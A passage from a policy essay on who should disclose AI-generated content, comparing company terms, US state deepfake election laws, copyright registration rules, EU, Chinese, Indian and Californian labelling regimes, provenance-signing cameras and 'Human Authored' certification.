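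Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone should enforce the duty. Fisher (2024), in *Something AI Should Tell You*, argues that labels would help people know what they are looking at and respect individual expression, and concludes that public platforms should enforce a duty to label. *Automated Propaganda*, an article in the same journal, argues that the law should not require labels on AI-generated political content, partly because people reason badly about politically relevant information, which includes the fact that a machine wrote a post.

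### What AI companies' terms forbid

Most people who use a commercial chatbot already have a contractual duty not to pass off its output as human work. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* prohibit "Representing that Output was human-generated when it was not". Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits claiming that content was "created solely by a human, in order to deceive". Writer's *Acceptable use policy*, which governs a writing product, has a similar ban.

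Anthropic's earlier policy banned "presenting results as human-generated", according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November 2026, instead bans impersonating real people or inventing personas "to falsely attribute content or mislead audiences about its origin", with an exception for clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction. It also forbids customers to "submit AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution".

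Most of these clauses prohibit false statements about AI use but do not require disclosure. A subscriber who tells the editor that no AI was involved breaks OpenAI's rule, but one who signs the column and says nothing arguably does not, because a plain byline does not describe how the text was written. Anthropic's attribution clause fits this second case better because it covers submitting the work. But what counts as "proper" attribution presumably depends on the magazine's rules, and some magazines have none.

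OpenAI does require disclosure in its *Sharing & publication policy*, a separate document that its European terms incorporate. People may publish writing made partly with OpenAI's API (the interface through which other software uses its models) if they attribute it to their own name or company and disclose the AI's role "in a way that no reader could possibly miss". Book authors must explain in a foreword, or somewhere similar, how much of the drafting and editing AI did. This is much stricter than the EU's rule for text that an editor has checked. However, the policy's suggested wording still credits GPT-3, a model from 2020, so OpenAI has probably not paid the policy much attention lately.

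Anthropic requires customers who use its models to give someone personal legal, medical or financial advice, where bad advice could do serious harm, to tell that person that AI helped produce it. A housing adviser would have to tell a tenant that AI helped produce the advice on their eviction notice, but would not have to name Claude or Anthropic. The rent-control column would not need a disclosure because it is general commentary.

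*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025 and found substantial variation in how strict and specific their restrictions were.

The usual penalty for breaking a company's terms by presenting AI output as human-made is losing the account. Meta's *Use Policy* for Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, also forbids this, but Meta has no account to close when someone runs the model on their own computer. Terms can also protect the company, as OpenAI's *Business terms* do by making the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". In *Getty*, a similar clause did not stop the judge from holding the developer responsible for marks that users could not control. Such a clause is easier to justify when a subscriber publishes AI output under a false byline, because the subscriber chose the byline.

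### Deepfakes in American elections

AdExchanger's *AI Disclosure Requirements* (2025) explains that no federal rule specifically requires advertisers or the media to disclose their use of AI. States have therefore legislated for particular uses, most often elections. More than twenty have passed laws on deceptive AI media in campaigns. Some ban it, at least near polling day, and others allow it with a notice.

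Washington's 2023 law lets a candidate sue the sponsor of an election advert that uses synthetic media to misrepresent the candidate's words or actions. The sponsor has a defence if the advert states that the material has been manipulated. In a picture or video, that notice must be at least as large as any other text. The *Evening Standard* would have failed this size requirement, because it printed Bradshaw's name in smaller type than the title.

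Florida's 2024 law requires a prescribed disclaimer on political adverts that use generative AI to show a real person doing something that never happened, if the aim is to injure a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot issue. If the disclaimer is missing, anyone named in the advert as paying for, sponsoring or approving it commits a misdemeanour.

Both laws regulate the sponsor, who may never have used an AI tool. Before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice. The political consultant Steve Kramer had commissioned it, and a New Orleans magician, Paul Carpenter, had made the recording. A duty on whoever operated the software would have fallen on Carpenter, although Kramer chose the message and the audience.

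Michigan's law applies to individual social media users as well as campaigns. In the 90 days before an election, it bars anyone from knowingly distributing a deceptive AI depiction of a person to harm a candidate and change votes by deceiving the public, unless the depiction carries a notice that the speech or conduct did not occur.

These laws protect an identifiable person whom the content misrepresents, so they resemble the borrowed-name case. They also regulate political speech, and courts have struck down some laws of this kind on free-speech grounds.

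### Declaring AI to the Copyright Office

American authors have copyright in their work as soon as they write it down, but they generally have to register it before they can sue for infringement. Early registration also lets them claim fixed statutory damages and legal fees. Since March 2023, the US Copyright Office has required applicants to disclose AI-generated material that is more than trivial and exclude it from their claim. If the subscriber rewrote half of the column, they could register their own passages and perhaps the arrangement of the whole, but they could not register a column they left unchanged.

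An applicant who conceals the AI's contribution risks losing the registration. The Copyright Office can cancel it, and a court can disregard it if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information that would have led the Office to refuse it. Knowingly making a false statement of a material fact in an application is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $2,500. But in *Unicolors v H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an applicant who misunderstood either the facts or the law had not knowingly given inaccurate information.

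The rule adds to the incentive to hide AI use that *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship* describes, because the more of a work AI produced, the more its owner loses by disclosing it. The Regulatory Review's *Uncovering Hidden AI in Commercial Artwork* (2026), a summary of the same article, notes that human creators can refine AI output and fold it into larger works, which leaves an examiner few signs of AI use.

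In 2022 the U.S. Copyright Office registered *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by the artist Kris Kashtanova, then learned from the artist's social media posts that the pictures came from the image generator Midjourney. In February 2023 it replaced the registration with a narrower one covering the text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the pictures. An artist who had not mentioned Midjourney would probably still have the original registration.

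Hiding the use of AI becomes riskier if a work's owner sues somebody for copying it, because the defendant then has a strong reason to investigate how the work was made and can demand drafts and chat records. The people best placed to enforce the duty are therefore those accused of infringement, and they will do so only when a work is valuable enough to litigate over.

The courts have settled the simplest copyright case, in which an applicant names an AI system as a work's only author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, filed such an application for a picture and was entirely open about the machine's role. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that the Copyright Act requires a human author, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal.

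That ruling did not decide how much a person working with AI must contribute to count as the author. Jason Allen raised this question with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a Midjourney picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Allen said he used at least 624 prompts to make it. The Copyright Office refused registration because he would not disclaim the AI-generated parts, and he sued in 2024. In a January 2025 report, the Office maintained that prompts alone do not give a person enough control to be the author. If the courts eventually accept that detailed prompting is authorship, users like Allen will have less to lose by disclosing.

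### Journals and Amazon's book service

Large academic publishers, including Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley and Taylor & Francis, require authors to declare their use of generative AI. They do not accept AI systems as authors, because a person has to answer for the work. Journal of Practice Theory's *Generative AI Policy* permits AI tools if their use is transparent and the article reflects the author's own judgement and argument, and it holds authors fully responsible for what they submit. A journal knows its authors' names and usually their employers, and it can reject or retract a paper, which can damage a career.

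Even in scholarship, some researchers doubt that disclosure should be compulsory. *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (Hosseini et al., 2025) argues that it has become impractical to separate the AI's sentences from the author's, and that disclosure could increase bias against researchers who are not native speakers of English. Hosseini et al. had earlier supported mandatory disclosure.

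Amazon's self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, has asked authors since September 2023 whether a book contains AI-generated text, images or translations. Authors must answer yes if an AI tool created the material, even if they edited it substantially afterwards. Authors who write the material themselves and use AI to edit it or suggest ideas do not have to declare anything. Amazon can remove books that break its rules, or close the author's account.

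Amazon does not show the declaration to shoppers, so a reader deciding whether to buy the subscriber's book on rent control will learn nothing from it, even if it is honest. The Copyright Office's records are public, but few readers would think to search them before buying a book.

### Personal use and the mayor

EU law exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from a deployer's duties. Until July 2026, it was unclear whether this exemption covered a private citizen who posts political content.

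In its May draft of the guidelines, the European Commission (2026) gave the example of someone who makes a deep fake of their town's mayor to criticise local policy and shares it publicly on social media. The draft required a label on the grounds that content which could affect public debate on a matter of public interest was not "purely" personal, even if its maker earned nothing from it.

The final text omits the mayor and takes the opposite position. The European Commission's list of excluded uses now includes deep fakes that people make in a personal capacity and spread on social media, as well as homework that students write with AI. The Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, confirms this reading.

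The boundary is now mainly economic. A person becomes a deployer by gaining a regular economic benefit from the activity, or by acting in a business, trade, occupation or freelance role. A retired critic of the mayor with 100,000 followers has no duty to label the video if the account earns nothing, but a small influencer who regularly earns money from deep fakes does. The exclusion also doesn't cover an employee who makes the video for a rival politician's campaign, because the employee is acting for a professional deployer. In that case, the campaign has the duty.

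The EU's exclusion spares ordinary people from studying the AI Act before they post a joke, but it also exempts some content that can do real damage. Michigan would treat the fake mayor differently if the mayor were standing for re-election within 90 days and the video were meant to deceive voters. The exclusion does not affect other laws, so the mayor might still have a defamation claim. The guidelines are not binding, so the Court of Justice could still adopt the draft's narrower reading of "purely".

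### Small breaches and anonymous critics

A general duty on users would produce a huge number of trivial breaches, in cover letters, product reviews and wedding speeches, and no agency could investigate each one. Supporters usually reply that the rule would still influence honest people. That influence would have some value, because people seem less inclined to credit AI than a person. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) describes an "AI ghostwriter effect", in which writers acknowledge AI's contribution less often than they would a human collaborator's.

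Existing duties on users mostly avoid the problem of policing so many people by applying when a user wants something an institution can refuse. A publisher can reject a scholar's paper, the Copyright Office can refuse to register an artist's work, and Amazon can decline to sell a self-published author's book. But someone who posts a fake video of a mayor from a new account has much less to lose.

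Enforcement also threatens anonymity. A "made with AI" label does not identify anyone, but an authority that wants to punish a missing label has to find out who posted the content. An anonymous tenant who used a chatbot to criticise a landlord could reasonably fear being identified more than the penalty. OpenAI's publication policy goes further by requiring attribution to the author's name or company, which seems to rule out anonymous publication. A better rule would require the label without the name and reserve investigation for serious cases such as paid political adverts.

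### How much help counts

Suppose the subscriber turns the column into a short book. AI drafts every chapter, and the subscriber rewrites it heavily and checks the facts. Amazon would require the subscriber to declare the AI use because AI created the original text. The Copyright Office would register the book except for the surviving AI passages. Under EU law, the subscriber's review would probably remove the need for a label if the subscriber took editorial responsibility for the book. The subscriber could therefore have to disclose the AI use to Amazon, which won't tell readers, but not to the readers.

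Platforms don't define AI-generated content consistently either. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports that only nine of 40 platforms explicitly defined it or related concepts, and raises the question of whether a threshold should depend on the tool, the degree of automation or the change to the scene depicted. Sekwenz proposes asking whether AI materially changed how people will understand the content, citing beauty filters, automatic captions, extended backgrounds and face swaps as borderline cases. This test is sensible for a judge but hard for an ordinary user to apply when posting a holiday photograph.

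The Conversation's *People are using AI to communicate without disclosing it* argues that people should disclose AI use in non-trivial cases, and accepts that what counts as trivial varies with social norms and context. In a comment on the forum post *Reasoning transparency demands AI-use disclosure* (2026), Morgan Fairless would find it ridiculous to disclose the use of a dictionary, but would want to know if 80 pages of calculations came from a calculator that makes random errors. Fairless would leave the matter to social norms. The comparison suggests that users should disclose AI use when the AI supplied anything a reader would need to check, a threshold that is workable for factual writing but does not help with a novel or a eulogy.

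Any threshold will burden some people more than others. Pursuit's *Don’t let AI give your eulogy* objects to people using AI to write their most personal messages, but acknowledges that it can be "a lifeline" for people with dyslexia or those writing in a second or third language. For them, a disclosure may also reveal a disability or lead others to doubt their competence, in addition to the usual disadvantages of admitting to AI use. Amazon's rule is particularly hard on translated work. A novelist who writes every word in Polish and uses AI to produce the English edition has to declare AI-generated content, whereas the EU does not require developers to mark ordinary translations.

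Lawmakers could exempt spelling, grammar and translation, as the EU has done for developers' marks. That would remove most of the unfairness, but it would also give dishonest users an excuse. A subscriber whose chatbot wrote the entire column could claim the chatbot had only corrected the grammar, and the magazine would struggle to disprove this from the text alone.

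## The case for sharing the duty and including platforms

A watermark would make it harder to believe a subscriber who claims to have used AI only to check grammar. If the developer's detector finds a mark throughout all eight hundred words, the subscriber has to explain how a grammar check rewrote the whole column. The subscriber's word proves very little by itself, and the magazine can use the mark to test it, though the mark doesn't prove who had the ideas.

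The main argument for dividing the duty is that no single party both knows how the content was made and can be relied on to tell readers. When a subscriber to an AI service uses it to write a magazine column, the developer knows that a machine produced the text but has no contact with readers. The magazine and the social network where the column is shared reach readers but may not know how it was written. The subscriber knows but has the most reason not to say so. Supporters therefore want the developer to mark the text, the publisher or user to declare that AI was used, and the platform to use those marks and declarations to label the column.

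The cost calculation changes when one party's precaution works only if another party also acts. Suppose again that a misleading column does 100 units of harm and the developer can mark it at a cost of 1, but the mark prevents the harm only if the platform reads it, at a cost of 2. A rule that binds only the developer leaves a total cost of 101, because the platform doesn't read the mark and the harm still occurs. Binding both reduces the total to 3.

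### A video of Haifa

Platforms also matter because the person who posts AI content may have no duty to label it. In June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page that claimed to be a news source posted a video of ruined buildings, with text presenting it as live footage from Haifa. The video closely resembled one on TikTok that Agence France-Presse had identified as AI-generated. The post received more than 700,000 views. Six people reported it, but neither Meta nor its outside fact-checkers reviewed it, according to *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* by the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions.

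Meta told the Oversight Board that the video did not need an AI label, but the Board ruled that Meta should have applied its stronger "High Risk AI" label. Meta generally gave videos even the ordinary label only if the person posting declared the use of AI or, rarely, if someone escalated the video to Meta's policy team. The Board called these mechanisms "neither robust nor comprehensive enough" for the volume of AI content, particularly in wartime. It told Meta to invest in detection, show Content Credentials wherever they are available, and publish the penalties for failing to declare AI use. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs new rules for AI-generated content* reports that Meta "welcomed" the decision.

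This was only one post, but it exposed a general weakness. The page was eligible to earn money through a Meta programme, so its owner stood to gain from viewers who believed the video. Whoever ran the page may also have copied the video from TikTok without using an AI system. A duty on AI users or deployers might therefore have missed them, and the platform was the only party certain to be involved.

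Checking the file for a mark would have helped only if the mark had survived the move between two services. The Board was also concerned by reports that Meta labelled only some of the output of its own AI tools. Meta is both developer and platform in those cases, so it could not blame another company for losing the mark.

### Who must do what in four jurisdictions

The EU's AI Act makes developers responsible for marking and deployers for labelling, and the Commission's guidelines exclude platforms and broadcasters that only transmit other people's content. The Digital Services Act separately requires platforms with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU to reduce systemic risks. Its Article 35(1)(k) lists prominent markings on realistic fake images, audio and video among the measures they can take.

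Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) explain in *Drowning in AI Slop* that labelling fakes under Article 35(1)(k) is an option and not a direct duty, although official guidance treats it as a clear expectation. The Commission's 2024 election guidelines recommend labelling them and keeping the label when people reshare them. Article 35(1)(k) is broader than the AI Act in that it covers fakes made with any technology, including Photoshop. But it omits text, so it creates no expectation that a social network will label the rent-control column.

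Rijsbosch and colleagues consider platform labels essential because the AI Act exempts people who post deep fakes in a personal capacity. On a forum with fewer than 45 million users, such a post can therefore circulate without the AI Act or the Digital Services Act requiring anyone to label it. Zolynski (2026), in *Deepfakes and Transparency Obligations*, also argues for using the two Acts together, with outside audits and data access for researchers, since malicious users will ignore their obligations.

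China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, assign duties to every party. Services that generate content must put a visible label on output likely to confuse the public, including text, and a hidden mark in the file's metadata, though one clause lets users ask for output without the visible label. People who post AI content must declare it. Platforms must check the metadata and label posts according to the strength of the evidence. They label a post as AI-generated if they find a mark, and as possibly AI-generated if they find no mark but the user has declared AI. If there is neither a mark nor a declaration but the platform detects other traces of AI, it labels the post as suspected AI-generated content. App stores must check the labelling arrangements of the AI apps they list.

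Amendments to India's rules for online intermediaries, in force since 20 February 2026, give platforms much more responsibility. Social media services with more than five million registered users in India must ask people who post whether the content is synthetic, use reasonable technical measures to check the answer, and label content confirmed as synthetic. A platform that knowingly allows unlabelled synthetic content can lose its legal protection from liability for users' posts. Services that offer generation tools must label the output and embed lasting metadata. The rules cover realistic audio and visual content, so they would apply to a cloned recording of the columnist reading the column but not to the column itself.

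The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the state's approach as labeling AI content "fake", labeling much real content "real", and displaying both labels online. California's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) extended the state's rules to the parties needed to label real content and display the labels. Its platform duties apply to social networks, file-sharing services, search engines and mass-messaging services with more than two million monthly users.

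A bill that the governor signed on 30 September 2026 rewrote those duties. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), platforms must, from 1 January 2027, detect provenance data, show users whether it identifies content as AI-made or camera-made, and let them inspect the details. They must not knowingly strip the data, as far as that is technically feasible. AB 853 also forbids sites that offer models for download from knowingly supplying one that does not mark its output, which covers open-weight models before people download them to their own computers. That rule was also due to start on 1 January 2027. Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must build in a provenance mark, switched on by default, in devices first produced for sale from 1 January 2028. Morgan Lewis gave the same dates for the download-site and device rules in August 2026, before the latest amendments.

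In California, AB 853 required platforms to read only marks that followed recognised industry standards, but the original act did not require developers to follow those standards. A developer could therefore have complied by using a mark that no platform had to read. SB 1000 now requires compatible marks, according to Morrison Foerster. The bill also abolished the duty to offer users a visible label. Its author had argued that visible labels imply that all unlabelled content is authentic.

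| | EU | China | India | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Machine-readable mark and detector | Visible label and hidden mark | Label and lasting metadata | Machine-readable mark and verification tool |
| Person who publishes or posts | Professionals label deep fakes and unreviewed public-interest text | Declares AI content | Declares AI content on large platforms | No duty under this act |
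| Platform | Largest must reduce systemic risks; labelling is one option | Checks for marks and labels according to the evidence | Obtains and checks declarations, then labels | Reads standard marks, displays them and must not knowingly strip them |
| Others | None | App stores | None | Model-hosting sites and device makers |
| Duty to mark or label text | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Federal law may limit the disclosure rules that states can impose on platforms. An earlier California statute, AB 2655, required large platforms to label certain deceptive election content as inauthentic in the 120 days before a vote. In *Transparency as a Regulatory Duty*, Sylvain (2026) reports that a federal judge found the statute pre-empted by Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Sylvain also reads *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case on state social media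 laws, as a strong sign that the Court would reject disclosure rules that burden platforms' editorial decisions.

The new platform duties should be easier to defend because a platform that displays a file's provenance data passes on information without having to decide whether a post is false. This argument rests on the law's design, and a court could still find that the state is compelling platforms to speak.

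### The borrowed-name case

Suppose the magazine prints the AI-written column under the name of the columnist who never saw it. The developer watermarks the text, as EU law requires. The magazine owes no label because its editor checks every figure. The social network carries the post without a label because the guidance on labels covers only images, audio and video. All three have complied with the disclosure rules, as has the subscriber if they relied on the editor's review, but the reader still believes the columnist wrote the column.

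China's design would work better, at least on paper. The writing app would have to label the text, and the subscriber would have to declare it when posting. If the subscriber deleted the label and said nothing, the platform could still mark the post as "suspected". But plain text loses its metadata when someone copies it, so the platform would have to guess whether the text was AI-generated.

Even a perfect label would not tell readers whether the columnist had agreed to the byline, and *Clark* suggests that many would notice only the byline. The columnist needs the platform to respond quickly to a complaint, and the Commission's guidelines preserve that remedy. Platforms must assess a notice of illegal content on its merits, and an AI label does not affect whether the content is legal.

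Sharing the duty works much better if the magazine also publishes a recording in the columnist's cloned voice. The developer has to mark the file, the magazine has to announce that the voice is artificial, and a large platform can read the mark and is officially encouraged to show a label. If the magazine leaves out the announcement, the platform may still detect the mark and label the recording. Listeners would then learn that the columnist had not spoken those words, though not whether the columnist had agreed to the cloning.

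### Passing the blame

When the label is missing, each party has an explanation, and all of the explanations can be true at once. The developer marked the file before it left the app, and the platform received no mark that it was required to read. The subscriber assumed the app would handle labelling, and nobody told the magazine about the AI.

Legislators make such excuses easier when they make a duty depend on what a company knows. Under SB 1000, a developer has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice once it knows that an identifiable licensee has altered its system so that it no longer complies. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report back. If the licensee does neither, or sends no report, the developer must tell the state's attorney general. Morrison Foerster notes, however, that developers have no duty to monitor their licensees. The 72-hour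 deadline may therefore never start for a developer that doesn't check on them.

The European Commission is firmer about deployers who rely on platforms. A company can use a platform's labelling tool to disclose its deep fake, but it remains responsible for the disclosure. It should also take proportionate steps, such as adding terms to its contracts with distributors, to make sure the audience sees the label.

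Joint liability would let an injured person recover the full loss from any party at fault, and the parties would then divide the bill. That would suit the columnist, who has a measurable loss and may not be able to find the subscriber. It does little for readers, whose individual losses are too small to sue over. It also doesn't remove the temptation to leave the precaution to somebody else, which Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa identified. A separate fine for each omitted step deals with that directly. An inspector can generate a picture, check it for a mark, upload it and see whether a label appears, without deciding who caused the reader's mistake.

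Another option is to make one party liable by default. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive does this for defective goods. If the injured person cannot identify a responsible manufacturer or importer in the EU, the shop becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. A disclosure law could similarly hold a magazine responsible for an unlabelled AI column unless it produced the contributor's signed statement and verified identity. *Wired* could not have done so for "Margaux Blanchard", and such a rule would have given it a reason to check before publication.

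The same rule would require a social network to collect the identity of everyone who posts, which is too much to demand for the sake of catching unlabelled columns. The default makes sense for publishers, who choose what they print and know whom they pay. Platforms should have a narrower duty to read and preserve marks and display what they find.

### Human work with an AI label

The more a platform has to rely on its own software to find AI-generated content, the more often it will label human work as AI. Suppose 1,000 columns appear on a social network, 100 of them AI-written, and the platform's software detects 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the human ones. The platform will label 90 AI columns and 18 human ones, so one label in six is wrong. If only 10 of the columns are AI-written, it will label 9 of them and about 20 human ones, so most of the labels are wrong.

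Marks can cause errors too. In 2024 Meta began to attach a "Made with AI" label to pictures whose metadata indicated AI tools. Photographers, including the former White House photographer Pete Souza, complained that it appeared on real photographs, and some blamed minor edits in ordinary software. Within months Meta changed the wording to "AI info". The new label doesn't imply that a real photograph was made with AI, but it gives viewers less information.

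Sekwenz cites a study of TikTok's COVID-19 warning labels in which 37.3% of the videos examined carried a warning despite containing only benign information, while 7.7% were harmful or misleading and had no warning. Those labels weren't about AI, but they show how badly labelling at scale can go. Platforms can also do more than label a post. In the EU's database of moderation decisions, they reported about 153 million restrictions under the heading of synthetic media between September 2023 and April 2026. About 130 million were removals, 19 million were demotions, which make a post less visible, and only 1.4 million were labels. The entries don't show that a post was restricted because it was synthetic, but platforms used removal and demotion far more often than labels.

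A columnist whose work is falsely labeled as AI-generated has little recourse under false attribution law, because the label does not name anyone else as the author. The columnist might have a defamation claim if readers took the label to mean that he or she had lied about writing the piece, but few writers could afford to bring one.

A law that penalises platforms only for missing labels encourages them to over-label, because they face no penalty for wrong labels. India's threat to withdraw legal protection creates some of this pressure, although platforms lose protection only for violations they know about. California puts less pressure on platforms because it requires them only to report standard provenance data, not to guess from the content whether AI made it. But the statute gives creators no way to contest what a platform displays.

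Sekwenz recommends explanations, corrections and appeals in which creators can supply evidence. Appeals like these only work if the label states its basis. A photographer who is told that a file's metadata names an AI tool can respond with the original file. A writer who is told only that software suspects AI has to prove they didn't use it, and may no longer have the drafts. Platforms should therefore keep labels based on a verified mark separate from labels based on suspicion, as China requires, and should not demote a post on suspicion alone.

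## The case for no general duty and for certifying human work

Some critics would avoid the problem of false labels by imposing no general duty to disclose AI use. They would punish deception regardless of the tool used, and leave it to people who want credit for human work to show that they did it.

### Punishing the lie

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free-speech group, objects to mandatory AI notices as compelled speech and argues that laws on fraud, forgery and defamation already cover the harmful uses. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *McIntyre v Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Ohio had fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. The Court struck down the ban on anonymous leaflets, partly because Ohio had other laws aimed at election lies.

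Existing law covers more of the own-name case than it seems to. Under the Fraud Act 2006, which applies in England and Wales, a person who dishonestly makes a false statement to gain money commits fraud, even if the statement is only implied. A subscriber who falsely tells the magazine that they wrote the rent-control column unaided, to earn the fee, could be guilty. A subscriber who only signs the column is probably safe, because a byline has never implied that the writer had no help. Opponents of a general duty can accept that result, because an editor who cares about AI use can ask, and a false answer then has legal consequences.

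According to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026), Austrian publishers rejected an "AI-free" sticker as unworkable and instead adopted a model contract that requires disclosure.

Legislators can also write a narrow rule for impersonation. Fábrega and colleagues describe one American bill, H 5450, that covers only realistic depictions of a person doing or saying something they did not. Such a rule would cover a cloned recording of the columnist but not a chatbot's essay on rent control.

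Some software developers go further and ban disclosure. AI Contribution Policies' *Human Responsible* (2026), a template that volunteer software projects can adopt, forbids contributors from attaching notes about AI tools. Contributors must still write their own descriptions and comments and be able to explain every line of code. The template treats the tools on a contributor's own machine as private and holds the contributor responsible for whatever they submit. The EU's editorial exception rests on similar reasoning.

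The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, makes a more practical objection in *AI Watermarking Won't Curb Disinformation* (2024). People who intend to deceive can remove a watermark or use a generator that never adds one, so a compulsory mark mostly labels honest people's work. That is true of determined propagandists, but a freelancer in a hurry is less likely to do either, and many undisclosed columns probably come from people like that.

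Laws against lying also depend on somebody discovering the lie, and a developer's watermark is one of the few things that could expose a subscriber who lies to an editor about using AI. The case against a general duty is much stronger for visible labels than for machine-readable marks, because an invisible mark doesn't force the subscriber to say anything and makes it easier to enforce the fraud laws these critics rely on.

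### A label on almost everything

Fábrega and colleagues define AI-generated content as any media that includes "any direct portions" of material from a generative tool. A report with one paragraph from a chatbot meets that definition, and so does a family photograph in which an AI tool has filled in the edge of the sky. If the law required labels on all such content, the labels would not help readers tell a fabricated interview from a real one that AI had tidied up. Readers might also come to ignore the labels, as has happened with California's Proposition 65, which requires businesses to warn people about exposure to listed chemicals. The notices are now on so many products and buildings that few people pay them any attention.

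AI content has not yet reached that point on social media. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a June 2025 audit by the research group AI Forensics, which searched Instagram and TikTok for common hashtags unrelated to AI and found AI-generated content in roughly a quarter of the top posts. Viewers can still learn something from a label that appears on a quarter of posts. The saturation argument is more convincing for text than for wholly synthetic video, because much ordinary writing now involves some AI help.

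Labels can also disadvantage creators who use them honestly. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that engagement can fall when content carries an AI label, which could discourage creators from disclosing. But if viewers turn away because they prefer human work, they have learned something they wanted to know. Rijsbosch and colleagues also cite research in which users generally valued AI labels and wanted to see them on all AI content. The loss of viewers is unfair when an honest creator loses them to a rival who hides their own use of AI.

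### What people infer from a missing label

Labelling only some AI content could make unlabelled content look more trustworthy than it is. Suppose 300 of 1,000 pictures are AI-generated and platforms label half of those. Of the 850 unlabelled pictures, 150 are AI-generated, or about 18%, compared with 30% of all 1,000. Viewers are right to trust an unlabelled picture a little more, but if they assume that platforms have caught everything, they will also trust the 150 that were missed.

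Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand (2020) found an effect of this kind with fact-checkers' warnings and called it the "implied truth effect". In their first experiment, 5,271 people recruited online rated the accuracy of true and false headlines, and some of them saw warnings on some of the false ones. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the headlines that carried them, but people who saw warnings rated the unmarked false headlines as more accurate than a control group that saw no warnings did.

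In a second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. The control group would have shared 29.8% of the false headlines. A group that saw warnings on some false headlines would have shared 16.1% of those with warnings and 36.2% of those without. A third group also saw "true" stamps on some accurate headlines, and would have shared 26.9% of the unmarked false ones. This is useful evidence for certification, because marking some genuine items removed the false reassurance that a missing warning gave. But the stamps meant that a fact-checker had verified the story, and few certificates of human authorship involve that much checking.

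Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested AI labels with more than 1,300 participants in the US and the EU in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*. Labels made false claims less credible when an AI image accompanied them. However, they also reduced belief in accurate claims shown with labelled AI images and increased belief in false claims shown with unlabelled, human-made images.

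Survey experiments can't show how large these effects are when people scroll through a feed for months. They also don't show that partial labelling does more harm than no labelling, since it reduced belief in the labelled falsehoods in both studies. But they weaken the common reply that partial labelling is at least better than none, especially since most of the audits that Rijsbosch and colleagues review found labels on at most half of AI posts.

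### Cameras that sign their photographs

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, argued at the end of 2025 that it would be more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media. He expected platforms to get worse at spotting AI content as models improved, and proposed that camera makers sign pictures as people take them. He did not call for an end to AI labels, so his position supports certifying real media but not the case against a general duty to disclose. His employer also has an interest in the proposal, since camera makers would do much of the work.

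A signing camera stores a secret key in its hardware. When the photographer takes a picture, the camera computes a digital fingerprint of the image and its metadata and signs it with the key. Anyone can use the manufacturer's public certificate to check that the file came from such a camera and that nobody has altered it since. If the photographer crops the picture in software that supports the C2PA standard, the software adds a signed record of the edit.

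In 2023, Leica released the M11-P, the first camera with Content Credentials built in. Google's Pixel 10 phones have attached them to every photograph from their camera app since 2025. California will require device makers to provide this kind of marking from 2028.

A valid signature does not prove that a photograph shows a real event, because a camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene or of a screen showing an AI image. Signatures also depend on the manufacturer's engineering. In 2025 a user discovered that the multiple-exposure mode on Nikon's Z6III could make the camera sign a picture it had not taken. Nikon suspended its authentication service and revoked the certificates it had issued.

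Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union has warned that schemes for certifying photographs would cast suspicion on pictures from people without approved devices. A bystander who films a police assault on an old phone could have more trouble being believed than a newspaper photographer with a new Leica. For at least the next few years, most genuine photographs will have no signature, so viewers should draw no conclusion from its absence.

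### What counts as "Human Authored"

Writers have no equivalent of cameras that sign their photographs, because a keyboard cannot detect whether a writer is composing or copying. Writers' organisations have turned to certification marks, which traders may use only if they meet the owner's conditions. The Authors Guild, the largest American writers' organisation, launched its "Human Authored" mark in January 2025. By early 2026, more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to Literary Hub.

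The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* allows a book to carry the certification mark only if humans wrote all but a trifling amount of its text. The Guild takes this limit from the US Copyright Office, so any passage that the author would have to exclude from a copyright claim disqualifies the book. Authors may use spelling and grammar tools that change single words, but not AI tools that rewrite whole sentences. They may use AI for a title or an index, which are outside the certified text, but may not put the mark on an AI-generated cover.

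Outlining is harder to classify. The Guild allows high-level brainstorming with AI but considers using it to develop characters and plot contrary to the spirit of the scheme, even if none of the AI's words appear in the book. A novelist who takes a plot from a chatbot and writes every sentence therefore meets the definition but goes against the spirit of the scheme. A ghostwritten memoir also meets the definition, as long as the ghostwriter was a person.

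The Guild certifies translations separately, so a novelist who used AI to translate a certified book would have to make clear that the mark applies only to the original text.

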